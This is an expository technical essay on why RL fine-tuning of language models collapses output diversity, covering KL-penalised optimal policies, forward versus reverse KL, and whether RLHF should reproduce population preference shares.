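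The natural gradient therefore preserves the ratio between equally good answers indefinitely when gradients are exact, but when they are sampled it can commit to a single answer after a run of luck. This can happen even if the discarded answers are no better than the winner, so training can eliminate equally good answers just as easily. By the test in the first section, settling on a worse answer is a failure of learning because perfect optimisation would fix it, though it would not necessarily restore an equally good answer that was lost.

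### A finite amount of reinforcement

Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, criticize ordinary training because it can keep reinforcing the same answer without limit. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5, and starts out equally likely to choose each. The baseline is a running estimate of the reward. It starts at 0 and jumps to the latest reward after each draw, because they set its learning rate to 1. The difference between reward and baseline is added directly to the logit of the chosen word.

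They propose replacing the general baseline with an estimate for the action taken, and call the result action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE). TD stands for temporal difference, a family of methods that learn from errors in predicted reward. The table shows both rules applied to the same four draws.

| Draw | Ordinary advantage | Chance of "wedding" | ACTDE | Chance of "wedding" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
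| wedding | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| party | −0.5 | 82% | 0.5 | 62% |
| party | 0 | 82% | 0 | 62% |
| wedding | 0.5 | 88% | 0 | 62% |

Under the ordinary rule, each switch from one word to the other adds 0.5 to the lead of "wedding", so the lead grows forever. ACTDE raises each word's logit by its reward once and then stops, because the model has learned to predict that reward. If pizza earns 10 and cookies earn 11, the ordinary rule always converges to cookies, while ACTDE, starting from even odds, ends at 27% pizza and 73% cookies.

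One commenter argued that the definition of the advantage is sound and that the oscillation comes from estimating an average with a constant learning rate. Turner answered that ACTDE converges even at a constant rate, so the oscillation did cause the collapse in the example. But the exact gradient shows that the collapse does not require oscillation. With a perfectly accurate baseline, the log-odds of "wedding" rise at p(1 − p), where p is its probability. That rate is always positive, so "wedding" still takes over. The commenter is therefore right that oscillation is not the general cause, but a more accurate baseline would only slow the collapse.

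ACTDE avoids this by giving up that maximum, which has drawbacks. In the model with two correct answers and one wrong one, it would keep the 5 to 3 ratio between the correct answers but leave the wrong answer at 8%. The result also depends on the scale of the rewards. If pizza earned 100 and cookies 110, the model would choose cookies 99.995% of the time. Another commenter pointed out that when the choice is between ice cream and a slap in the face, nobody wants a mixture once they know which is better.

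Einhorn tested ACTDE on a small transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The pay-offs made alternating between cooperation and defection the best strategy. PPO immediately learned to alternate. With ACTDE, the model began by alternating with high probability, then drifted towards a mixed strategy over thousands of rounds of training, though results varied across trials. Turner and Einhorn suspected that it was converging to an even split between the two moves, which would mean that the rewards had stopped influencing it. They also tried to compare the two methods on text adventure games, but the language models failed to learn the games.

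Turner stood by the theoretical analysis but doubted how widely it applied. He had first blamed RLHF for mode collapse in language models, but later evidence persuaded him that it was less responsible than he had thought.

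## What a penalty for leaving the reference model repairs

Average reward has no term for variety, but developers of chat models rarely maximise average reward alone. They usually subtract the KL penalty. If π_ref is the policy of the reference model, the penalised objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is not linear in the probabilities, so the proof that some optimal policy always gives the same answer no longer applies. With the penalty, the only optimal policy can be a mixture of answers. The variety in that mixture depends on β, the gaps between rewards, and the reference model.

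### The best policy under the penalty

The optimum has a short formula. Since r(y) equals β times the logarithm of e^{r(y)/β}, the two sums combine into one:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The terms in the denominator do not add up to 1 across answers. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

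The objective then becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*), where KL(π‖π\*) is the divergence of the trained policy from π\*. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π\* is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity as a shortfall from the maximum, equal to β times the policy's divergence from π\*. Training with the penalty therefore moves the model towards the target distribution π\*.

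*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula by setting derivatives to zero. At the optimum, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every answer. A mixture of answers can therefore be optimal, because the penalty on an answer grows as its probability rises above its starting level, until adding more probability to it is worth no more than adding it to another answer.

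For the three answers that earned 0.90, 0.89 and 0.20 and started at 50, 30 and 20%, the formula gives these targets:

| β | A (0.90) | B (0.89) | C (0.20) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 33.1% | 11.1% | 0.819 |
| 0.1 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 0.02% | 0.896 |
| 0.01 | 81.9% | 18.1% | almost 0 | 0.898 |
| 0.001 | 99.997% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 0.900 |

With the penalty at β = 0.1, the model almost never gives the bad answer and keeps the two good ones close to their original ratio of 5 to 3, which is what many designers would want. At β = 0.001, it almost never gives the second good answer either, and its average reward is less than 0.004 higher.

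As described earlier, exact natural gradient ascent on average reward, with no penalty, multiplies each starting probability by e^{tr}, where t is training time. It therefore reaches the penalised target for β = 0.1 at t = 10. In this idealised setting, choosing β is equivalent to choosing when to stop training.

### Reward as evidence

Bayes' rule updates beliefs by multiplying the prior odds by the strength of the new evidence. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for π\* as this kind of update, with the reference model as the prior, e^{r(y)/β} as the evidence from the reward, and π\* as the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of A against B are 5 to 3. The reward gap of 0.01 multiplies them by about 1.1 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.001.

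On this reading, training with the penalty is *variational inference*, a standard method that adjusts a manageable distribution until it is as close as possible to a posterior that is hard to sample from. The choice of target doesn't depend on the method used to approximate it, and variational inference is only one of several. For example, a developer who wants a model that never swears could define the target as the reference model with all swearing removed. They could then train a network to approximate that target, or leave the network alone and discard every text that contains a swear word.

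Korbak and colleagues also argue that the divergence, rather than reward maximisation, explains why the penalised method works. Maximising reward without the penalty produces degenerate text. Methods that bring a model closer to a chosen target without maximising reward, such as the one Khalifa and colleagues developed, work well.

The Bayesian reading explains the form of the objective but leaves open the value of β, its most important number. β sets the strength of the evidence, which would ordinarily come from data, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective offers limited guidance on how to choose it. If β is small enough, the posterior is almost as narrow as the policy that maximises reward alone.

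### Comparing two answers under the target

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because π\* gives every option some probability if the reference model does. The premise is correct, but an answer's probability can be positive and still too small for anyone ever to see that answer.

GX-Chen and colleagues measure how small by taking the ratio of two answers, in which Z cancels:

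$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Suppose first that the reference model gives both answers equally often. The ratio is then e^(reward gap/β). For a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, it is e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43. At β = 0.1, the same gap gives a ratio of only 2.7. The smaller β is realistic. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used β = 0.001 to train its reasoning model R1.

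*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) turns this into a threshold for whole strategies, or ways of solving a problem. If the best strategy starts at 10% and every other strategy earns at least 6.8β less reward, the target gives the best one more than 99% of the probability. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.0068 is enough. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the effect on a bandit with 100 options, all equally likely at the start. Training with a small β collapsed onto the highest-reward option, while training with a large β covered the good options better, though not perfectly, and left more probability on bad ones.

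When the two answers earn the same reward, the last term disappears, and β with it. If the reference model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, the target does too, at every value of β. This repairs one fault described earlier, because plain gradient ascent widens the lead of the more likely of two tied answers, while the target keeps the lead unchanged. But the target never narrows the lead, so a correct answer that the reference model rarely gives stays rare.

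GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a form of collapse by design. That seems too strong, because the objective doesn't remove variety among correct answers. If the reference model spreads its correct answers evenly over a thousand solutions, the target does the same. The target is narrow only when the reference model already was, with nearly all of its correct answers being the same solution.

An entropy bonus changes this result. When developers add one with weight η to the KL penalty, the best policy becomes proportional to

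$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\,e^{r(y)/(\beta+\eta)}$$

With η equal to β, a ratio of 15 between tied answers shrinks to its square root, about 3.9. But the bonus flattens the reference model everywhere, so it also raises the probability of answers that are rare because they are bad. It doesn't remove the exponential effect of reward gaps either.

To test the case of equal rewards on a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, for a random number that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned 1 if the format was correct, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the untrained model preferred. (A modified reward, one of the repairs described later, kept both numbers in many runs.)

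The formula doesn't fully account for the observed collapse. At the target, 1 and 2 keep the ratio they had in the untrained model. If that ratio was 15 to 1, about 6% of the correct answers should still have been 2. The target also keeps 1 ahead, so any run that settled on 2 moved in the wrong direction. The drift and early commitment that sampled gradients cause are a likelier explanation for those runs than the shape of the target.

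When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β decides which answer comes out ahead. The two answers are equally likely under the target when

$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2)-r(y_1)}{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the more familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while the better answer has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The optimal policy gives the two answers equal probability when the penalty coefficient is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132.

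| β | Familiar answer to better answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 to 1 |
| 0.15 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.132 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 1 to 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 11 billion |

The two answers stay within a factor of three of each other only if β is between about 0.08 and 0.31. A third good answer would have its own balance points with each of the other two, and these points would all differ for another prompt. A training run normally uses one β for everything, so tuning can't satisfy every prompt at once. This supports Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning.

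### Reversing the direction of the penalty

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is the *reverse* KL. It averages over the trained model's outputs, so an answer the model has stopped giving no longer contributes to it. The *forward* KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's outputs and grows without limit as the trained model's probability for any of them approaches zero. Textbooks therefore call the reverse KL "mode-seeking" and the forward KL "mass-covering", and a forward penalty looks like an obvious remedy for lost variety.

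GX-Chen and colleagues work out the best policy under a forward penalty. Provided the reference model can produce at least one of the top-scoring answers, it is

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep exactly the ratio they had in the reference model. As β falls, Λ approaches the highest reward, the denominator for the best answer approaches zero, and that answer takes nearly all the probability.

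The forward penalty concentrates probability much less than the reverse penalty does, though. For two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the forward penalty gives a ratio of about 200 to 1, while the reverse penalty gives e^100 to 1. With the forward penalty, a developer who draws a few hundred samples would probably see the lower-reward answer. The forward penalty also keeps more probability on bad answers. In the example with A, B and C at β = 0.1, it leaves C at 2.6%, about a hundred times as much as the reverse penalty does.

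Maximising reward minus a reverse-KL penalty is the same as reducing the reverse KL to π\*. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, maximising reward minus a forward-KL penalty is not the same as reducing the forward KL to any fixed distribution. They also note that GRPO may have estimated the forward KL by accident when its designers meant to use the reverse.

The first version of the paper by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues said that coverage depends mainly on β and on the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities, not on the type of KL. The abstract of the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), counts the type of penalty among the things that shape the target. It says that under common settings, such as a small β or equal rewards for all correct answers, both types "tend to"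 specify targets concentrated on a single high-reward region. The weaker wording fits the formulas better, since 200 to 1 and e^100 to 1 are very different outcomes, and equal rewards produce a narrow target only if the reference model is already lopsided.

### The filtered model and what a network can reach

When a program marks answers only as correct or incorrect, all correct answers get the same reward. As β falls toward zero, the target gives less and less probability to wrong answers and approaches the filtered model, which keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Dymetman proves this and shows that, of all policies that are always correct, the filtered model is the closest to the reference model in reverse KL. In this limit, the penalty therefore selects one of the many policies that maximise the unpenalised objective.

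Dymetman also gives a formula for the share of correct answers under the target distribution. A developer who wants 90% needs β = 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. The same β therefore produces different shares of correct answers for different models and prompts, and Dymetman suggests specifying the desired share instead of β.

The penalty's problems begin when the network can't represent the target. In Dymetman's toy model with five outputs, the filtered model gives the three correct outputs 20%, 44% and 36% of the time. Suppose training can't produce this model, only one of two imperfect candidates. Candidate π₃ keeps the filtered model's proportions among the correct outputs but makes errors 7% of the time. Candidate π₄ makes errors only 2% of the time, but it gives the third correct output 88% of the time and the other two 5%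 each.

The table compares them with the filtered model and a policy that always gives the first answer. Distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The last two columns apply the penalised objective to Dymetman's candidates.

| Policy | Correct | Distance from filtered model | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 100% | 0 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
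| π₃ | 93% | 0.07 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| π₄ | 98% | 0.54 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| Always the first answer | 100% | 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

At β = 0.1, π₃ scores higher than π₄. Below about β = 0.064, π₄ scores higher because its five-percentage-point advantage in accuracy outweighs its larger penalty. At β = 0.01, even the policy that always gives the first answer scores higher than both. The filtered model still ranks first, but if it is unattainable, repeating that one correct answer gives the next highest score.

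A language model may well be in this position. To give one fixed answer, the network only has to make the right token likely at each step, but to reproduce the filtered model, it has to compute at each step how many ways of continuing will end in a correct answer. Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple checks, no standard language model can do this exactly.

He demonstrates the effect on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The reference model is right about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses its third token based only on the second, so it can't copy the first. At β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, the sequences it can get right by repeating the previous token. At β = 0.1, it produces 000 alone 97% of the time, and at β = 0.01 more than 99%. The filtered model would put almost half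 of its probability on the six correct sequences that have a different token in the middle.

As Dymetman stresses, the same limited network could come much closer to the filtered model. But the version with the smallest forward KL from the filtered model is correct only 39% of the time, barely better than the reference model. Someone who needs correct answers might reasonably choose the collapsed model, so the example demonstrates a forced choice between accuracy and variety, in which a small β favours accuracy.

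### A narrow target, an unreachable target and mode-seeking

GX-Chen and colleagues think the problem is the target distribution. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher, Dymetman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the target is sound and that diversity is lost because of the reverse KL used to approach it. Both groups agree on the target's formula and that answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions under it. For correct-or-incorrect rewards, they disagree mostly about what a good policy is. Kruszewski and colleagues think the original proportions are worth preserving, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues want every good answer to be about equally likely.

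When rewards are graded, the narrow target is a sufficient explanation. It requires only reward gaps several times larger than β, and it holds even with a perfect optimiser and an unlimited network. Chat models trained on reward-model scores can easily meet that condition. Models trained on a mechanical check have no reward gaps among correct answers, so their target is narrow only if the reference model was already narrow.

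Mode-seeking happens only when something keeps the model from matching its target. The textbook example fits a single bell curve to a target with two separate peaks. Minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a flexible enough distribution, minimising either divergence recovers both peaks. Dymetman's account is best understood as the textbook one with this condition made explicit, since a small β leads to a few safe answers only because the network, or the path of training, keeps the trained model from matching the filtered model.

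RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, an online course on these methods, points out that reinforcement learning minimises a reverse KL only when the objective includes the penalty, which many recent training runs omit. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs that the program Lean could check. Their standard GRPO run, which had no penalty (β = 0), lost coverage, meaning that it solved fewer problems at least once in 256 attempts. On one problem it wrote the same proof 16 times out of 16. A GRPO run with β = 0.1 raised accuracy with little change in coverage, so the reverse penalty preserved variety in this experiment.

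Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, report less favourable results. Models trained on mathematics and database queries lost coverage with or without a reverse KL penalty, and on unfamiliar tasks those trained with the penalty did worse than those trained without it. After training, the models solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. A method based on the forward KL improved both accuracy on a single attempt and coverage over many attempts.

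Li and colleagues' method does more than reverse the penalty, which is why its result only seems to contradict the finding that a forward penalty doesn't solve the problem. They first separate out the prompts that the original model already answers almost perfectly. On those prompts they drop the reward and train the model only to stay close to its original answers, using samples checked for correctness. On the harder prompts they use the reward and no penalty. The forward KL is never combined with a reward, so the formula with Λ doesn't describe the result. The procedure is closer to training directly on samples from the filtered model.

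Dymetman's analysis supports this use of the forward KL. The reverse KL from the filtered model is infinite for any network that gives wrong answers even a tiny probability, so it can't serve as a training objective. The forward KL is finite and penalises the network for every correct answer it drops. Minimising the forward KL to a good target seems to help, but this is different from adding a forward KL penalty to a reward.

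Huang and colleagues offer the most direct measurement of what the penalty controls. They took a mathematics model at its best point, used that version as the reference, and continued training with β between 0.001 and 1. Up to β = 0.1, the penalty only delayed a decline in accuracy on new problems. At β = 1, it prevented the decline but also stopped further improvement. Increasing β sharply reduced the reverse KL from the reference, while the forward KL fell much more slowly. They conclude that the model was abandoning valid ways of reasoning without being penalized for it.

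The decline in accuracy is a failure of the penalty, but the gap between the two divergences is weaker evidence of lost variety, because a model that stops giving wrong answers also moves far from the reference in forward KL. Showing that a model has lost good answers requires counting the good answers. In Dymetman's toy model at β = 0.1, the exact target keeps every correct answer in its original proportion, yet its reverse KL from the reference is 0.69 and its forward KL is 4.3.

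It is still unclear whether the limits of the network or the path of training does more damage. Kruszewski and colleagues propose starting with a divergence that favours coverage and moving gradually towards the reverse KL. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained near the reverse KL throughout, the path matters. A small result from Dymetman suggests that it does. When he let the third token depend on both earlier ones, the network could represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed when trained from the reference model with a very small β. Starting from a model trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

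## Minority preferences under an exact model of the population

When a developer fits a reward to people's comparisons, the gap between two answers' rewards encodes what share of people prefer one to the other. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that training does not keep a minority's preference in proportion, even when the reward model is an "oracle" that represents human preferences exactly.

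### How a reward encodes a division of opinion

Standard RLHF relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which assumes that the share of people who prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

The gap r(y₁) − r(y₂) is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that a person prefers y₁ to y₂. It is 0 for an even split, 0.85 for a 70–30 split, and 4.6 for a 99–1 split. Xiao and colleagues show that if the population fits this model, training on its full distribution of comparisons recovers the true rewards.

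Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. In an exact reward model, the rewards for the two answers differ by 0.04. A policy that maximises average reward without a penalty always gives the majority's answer, and 49% of the population never see the one they prefer. Xiao and colleagues call the near disappearance of minority preferences *preference collapse*. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that the policy would switch completely to the other answer if two people in every hundred changed their minds.

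### Apples and oranges

Suppose 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, and training includes the KL penalty. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of apples over oranges by e^(reward gap/β), which here is (7/3)^(1/β).

| β | Apples, if the reference model says apples 50% of the time | Apples, if it says apples 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 21% |
| 1 | 70% | 37% |
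| 0.38 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.92% |

With an evenly split reference model and β = 1, the policy matches the population. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power and nearly eliminates oranges. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same power law and reports that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.01, even the 51 to 49 split becomes 98 to 2.

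The reference model separately distorts the shares. If it outputs "apples" 20% of the time, its odds of 1 to 4 combine with the population's 7 to 3 to give 7 to 12, or 37% apples. An exact reward already contains the preferences of the whole population, so the prior adds no information, although the Bayesian reading treats this result as a reasonable compromise between prior and evidence. A β of 0.38 cancels the distortion here, but again no single β suits every question. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with another member of the same broad family does not remove the reference model's influence.

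### A regulariser that matches the shares

Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty or bonus that would make the optimal policy reproduce the population's shares. With several answers, they define the target by extending Bradley–Terry to

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

They add an unknown function R of each answer's probability to its reward, and maximise

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl(r_i + R(\pi_i)\bigr)$$

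subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, a small increase in any answer's probability must be worth the same, so r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) is equal for all answers. The target policy requires r_i = log π_i plus a constant. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\bigl(\pi R(\pi)\bigr) = -\log\pi + \text{constant}$$

and integrating gives

$$R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

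The constants don't affect the optimum, since each adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy. The remaining term is −log π, and its average under the policy is the entropy. The *preference matching* objective is therefore average reward plus an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1. In the fruit example, moving from all apples to 70% apples lowers the average reward by 0.25 but raises the entropy by 0.61. Any further move towards oranges would lower the average reward by more than it raised the entropy.

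The ordinary KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a penalty on answers that the reference model rarely gives, both with weight β. Slocum and colleagues separate the two so that a developer can set their weights independently. With an entropy weight of 1 and a reference weight of 0.1, the model that started at 20% apples would end at 67%, compared with 99.92% under the ordinary penalty at β = 0.1.

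Removing the reference model works for a choice between two fruits but badly for text. Suppose a sensible answer is 22,000 times as likely as any one string of nonsense, which corresponds to a reward gap of 10. A million such strings would together take 98% of the probability. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model, with the pure entropy bonus, its perplexity rose to 2,344, about equivalent to an even choice among 2,344 tokens at each step. Under standard RLHF it was about 7. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only where the reference model's probability exceeded a threshold, and kept the KL penalty elsewhere.

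### The 2024 experiments

Xiao and colleagues tested this conditional version on OPT-1.3B and Meta's Llama-2-7B, both now several generations old. For each test prompt, they sampled two answers and calculated how the trained model divided its probability between them. They measured the KL divergence of this division from the one implied by the reward model. The table shows the pairs of runs that their headline figures come from.

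| Model and method | Divergence | Answer length (tokens) | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, standard (β = 0.1) | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, preference matching | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |
| Llama-2-7B, standard (β = 1) | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, preference matching | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |

The divergence fell by 41% and 29%, but 1.57 is still far from a match. The divergence would be only 1.20 if the reward model implied a 70 to 30 split and the trained model always gave the less popular answer. The comparison is also with a trained reward model rather than people, so we can't tell from it whether either model's answers reflect anyone's opinions.

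The OPT-1.3B result is harder to interpret because Xiao and colleagues divided the trained reward by β before computing the shares to match, treating β as a way to calibrate an imperfect reward model. At β = 0.1, this turns a learned preference of 70 to 30 into a target of 99.98 to 0.02, so a model can have a low divergence and still show the collapse the method is meant to prevent. At β = 1, where the target is the learned preference itself, the improvement was smaller, from 1.17 to 0.89.

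Comparing whole answers is also difficult because probability falls quickly with length. At a perplexity of 5, ten extra tokens make an answer about ten million times less probable, even if it expresses the same opinion. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model's preferences between sampled pairs were mostly close to 0 or 1, and suggest that length may be the reason. A lopsided preference between two texts is therefore weak evidence about whether an opinion has disappeared, since a model can express that opinion in many other wordings. Reported entropy fell in both experiments, even though the method rewards it. These figures are probably averages per token, so the much longer answers could still be more varied overall.

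### When comparisons do not reveal the shares

With two options, the share of people who prefer apples to oranges is also the share whose first choice is apples. With three options, pairwise preferences no longer determine first-choice shares. Suppose half of a population ranks coffee first, tea second and water third, and the other half ranks them in the reverse order. Every pair of drinks splits 50 to 50. The pairs also split evenly in a second population, where half the people rank tea, coffee, water and the other half water, coffee, tea. Tea is nobody's first choice in the first population and the first choice of half the people in the second, yet an exact Bradley–Terry model gives all three drinks the same reward in both. Preference matching would therefore serve each drink a third of the time in both populations. Kim and colleagues show that no method based only on pairwise comparisons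 can always recover first-choice shares.

Wording causes a similar problem. If there is one way to recommend apples and ten equally popular ways to recommend oranges, the preference matching formula gives apples 7 parts and oranges 10 × 3 parts, so apples fall to 19% even though nobody's taste has changed. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn of the same effect when a system gives several perspectives equal weight, because splitting one perspective in two increases its influence.

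Kim and colleagues accept that the exact share of people who rank each option first can't be determined, and use comparisons to set an upper limit on it. If 80% of people prefer film A to film B, at most 20% can have B as their first choice. Their policy recommends films in proportion to these limits. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, measuring how often people would prefer a policy's recommendation to a random one. People would prefer the reward-maximising policy's recommendation 78% of the time, but it never recommended some people's favourites. The figure for the proportional policy was only 60%, but it recommended every film at a rate of at least 49% of that film's share of first choices.

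In other cases, a single reward can't even represent the comparisons. Suppose 60% of people rank coffee, tea, water, and 40% rank tea, water, coffee. A majority prefers coffee to either alternative, but a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to evenly sampled pairs ranks tea first, because everyone prefers tea to water. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning implicitly follows this voting rule, the *Borda count*, when the data omit something that affects people's judgements, such as who is answering. It also shows that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. Here, the coffee drinkers could make coffee rank first by falsely ranking water above tea.

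*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves a related impossibility result for aligning a model to diverse groups with one reward, and proposes maximising the satisfaction of the worst-served group. Group preferences can also be cyclic. Suppose a third of people rank coffee over tea over water, a third rank tea over water over coffee, and a third rank water over coffee over tea. Then two-thirds prefer coffee to tea, two-thirds prefer tea to water, and two-thirds prefer water to coffee. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward model can represent such a cycle, since coffee would need a higher reward than itself.

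These are faults of specification, but in the apples and oranges example the reward is exact and the shares are still lost. One alternative to a reward is to treat alignment as a game in which a policy is trained to produce answers that people prefer to those of any rival policy. This approach can handle cyclic preferences, but *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that it can't match preferences in general and can collapse to a single response even when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

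### Language models and opinion surveys

More recent studies compare models directly with survey results. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey to compare three base models, trained only to continue text, with versions further trained as assistants. In one test, each model answered repeatedly as a survey participant. In the other, it stated what percentage of people would choose each option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the survey results, where 0 is a perfect match.

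| Model | Base, sampled answers | Assistant, sampled answers | Base, stated percentages | Assistant, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

In their own answers, assistants were much worse than base models at reproducing the range of opinion, but they were usually better at describing it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested only on stated percentages, did best at 0.142. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes the same gap: a model's answer probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options, unlike the percentages it states. So a model can retain information about minority opinions that rarely appear in its answers.

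These results are consistent with preference collapse but don't establish that the RLHF objective caused it, because assistant training involves several stages. Base models are also a modest standard for comparison. Giving all four options equal probability yields a distance of 0.271, and the base models' sampled answers beat that in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

Developers can also train on the percentages themselves. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to give each survey option a probability equal to its share of respondents. On unseen questions, the model's mean distance from the survey fell from 0.22 to 0.13. This measure also counts how far apart the options are on the scale, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table. But when Jo trained the model on answers from the game show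 *Family Feud*, it lost some of its creative ability. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), a training method designed to cover whole distributions, produced the best-calibrated model in 9 of 15 comparisons with base and assistant models.

*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) generates perspectives for different demographic groups and combines the resulting predictions, without extra training. Its predictions diverged from survey opinion 8.4 to 26.4% less than those of an earlier method, which combined models of different communities.

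A model can match a population's overall views while misrepresenting every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equally large groups, one with 80% support for an option and the other with 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' views still gives the correct overall figure of 50%. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, assistants playing members of particular groups made the differences between groups about twice as large as they were.

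### Whether an assistant should reproduce the shares

Xiao and colleagues call the departure from population shares a bias, which assumes that an assistant should reproduce those shares. They limit this to questions without a single correct answer, but even there the aim is questionable. Suppose the assistant has to recommend one fruit to someone whose taste it doesn't know. If it always recommends apples, 70% of people get the fruit they prefer. If it recommends apples 70% of the time, only 58% do (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). People who prefer oranges now get them 30% of the time instead of never, but their total gain is smaller than the majority's total loss. The policy that ends at 37% apples is hard to defend whether the aim is to match population shares or to satisfy as many people as possible. It satisfies only 45% of people and recommends the minority's choice more often than the majority's.

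Matching the proportions of preferences in the population is also a poor aim when disagreement comes from mistakes, because favouring the majority then filters out noise. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset they used, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. Their method worked best with more diversity than standard training gives, but less than full proportionality.

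Matching a model's answer probabilities to population shares makes most sense when someone will look at many answers together, as in a simulated survey. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. But a manager who asks the model once gets one recommendation, however well its probabilities match the customers. An explicit estimate of the split would be more useful, and assistants are usually better than base models at giving one.

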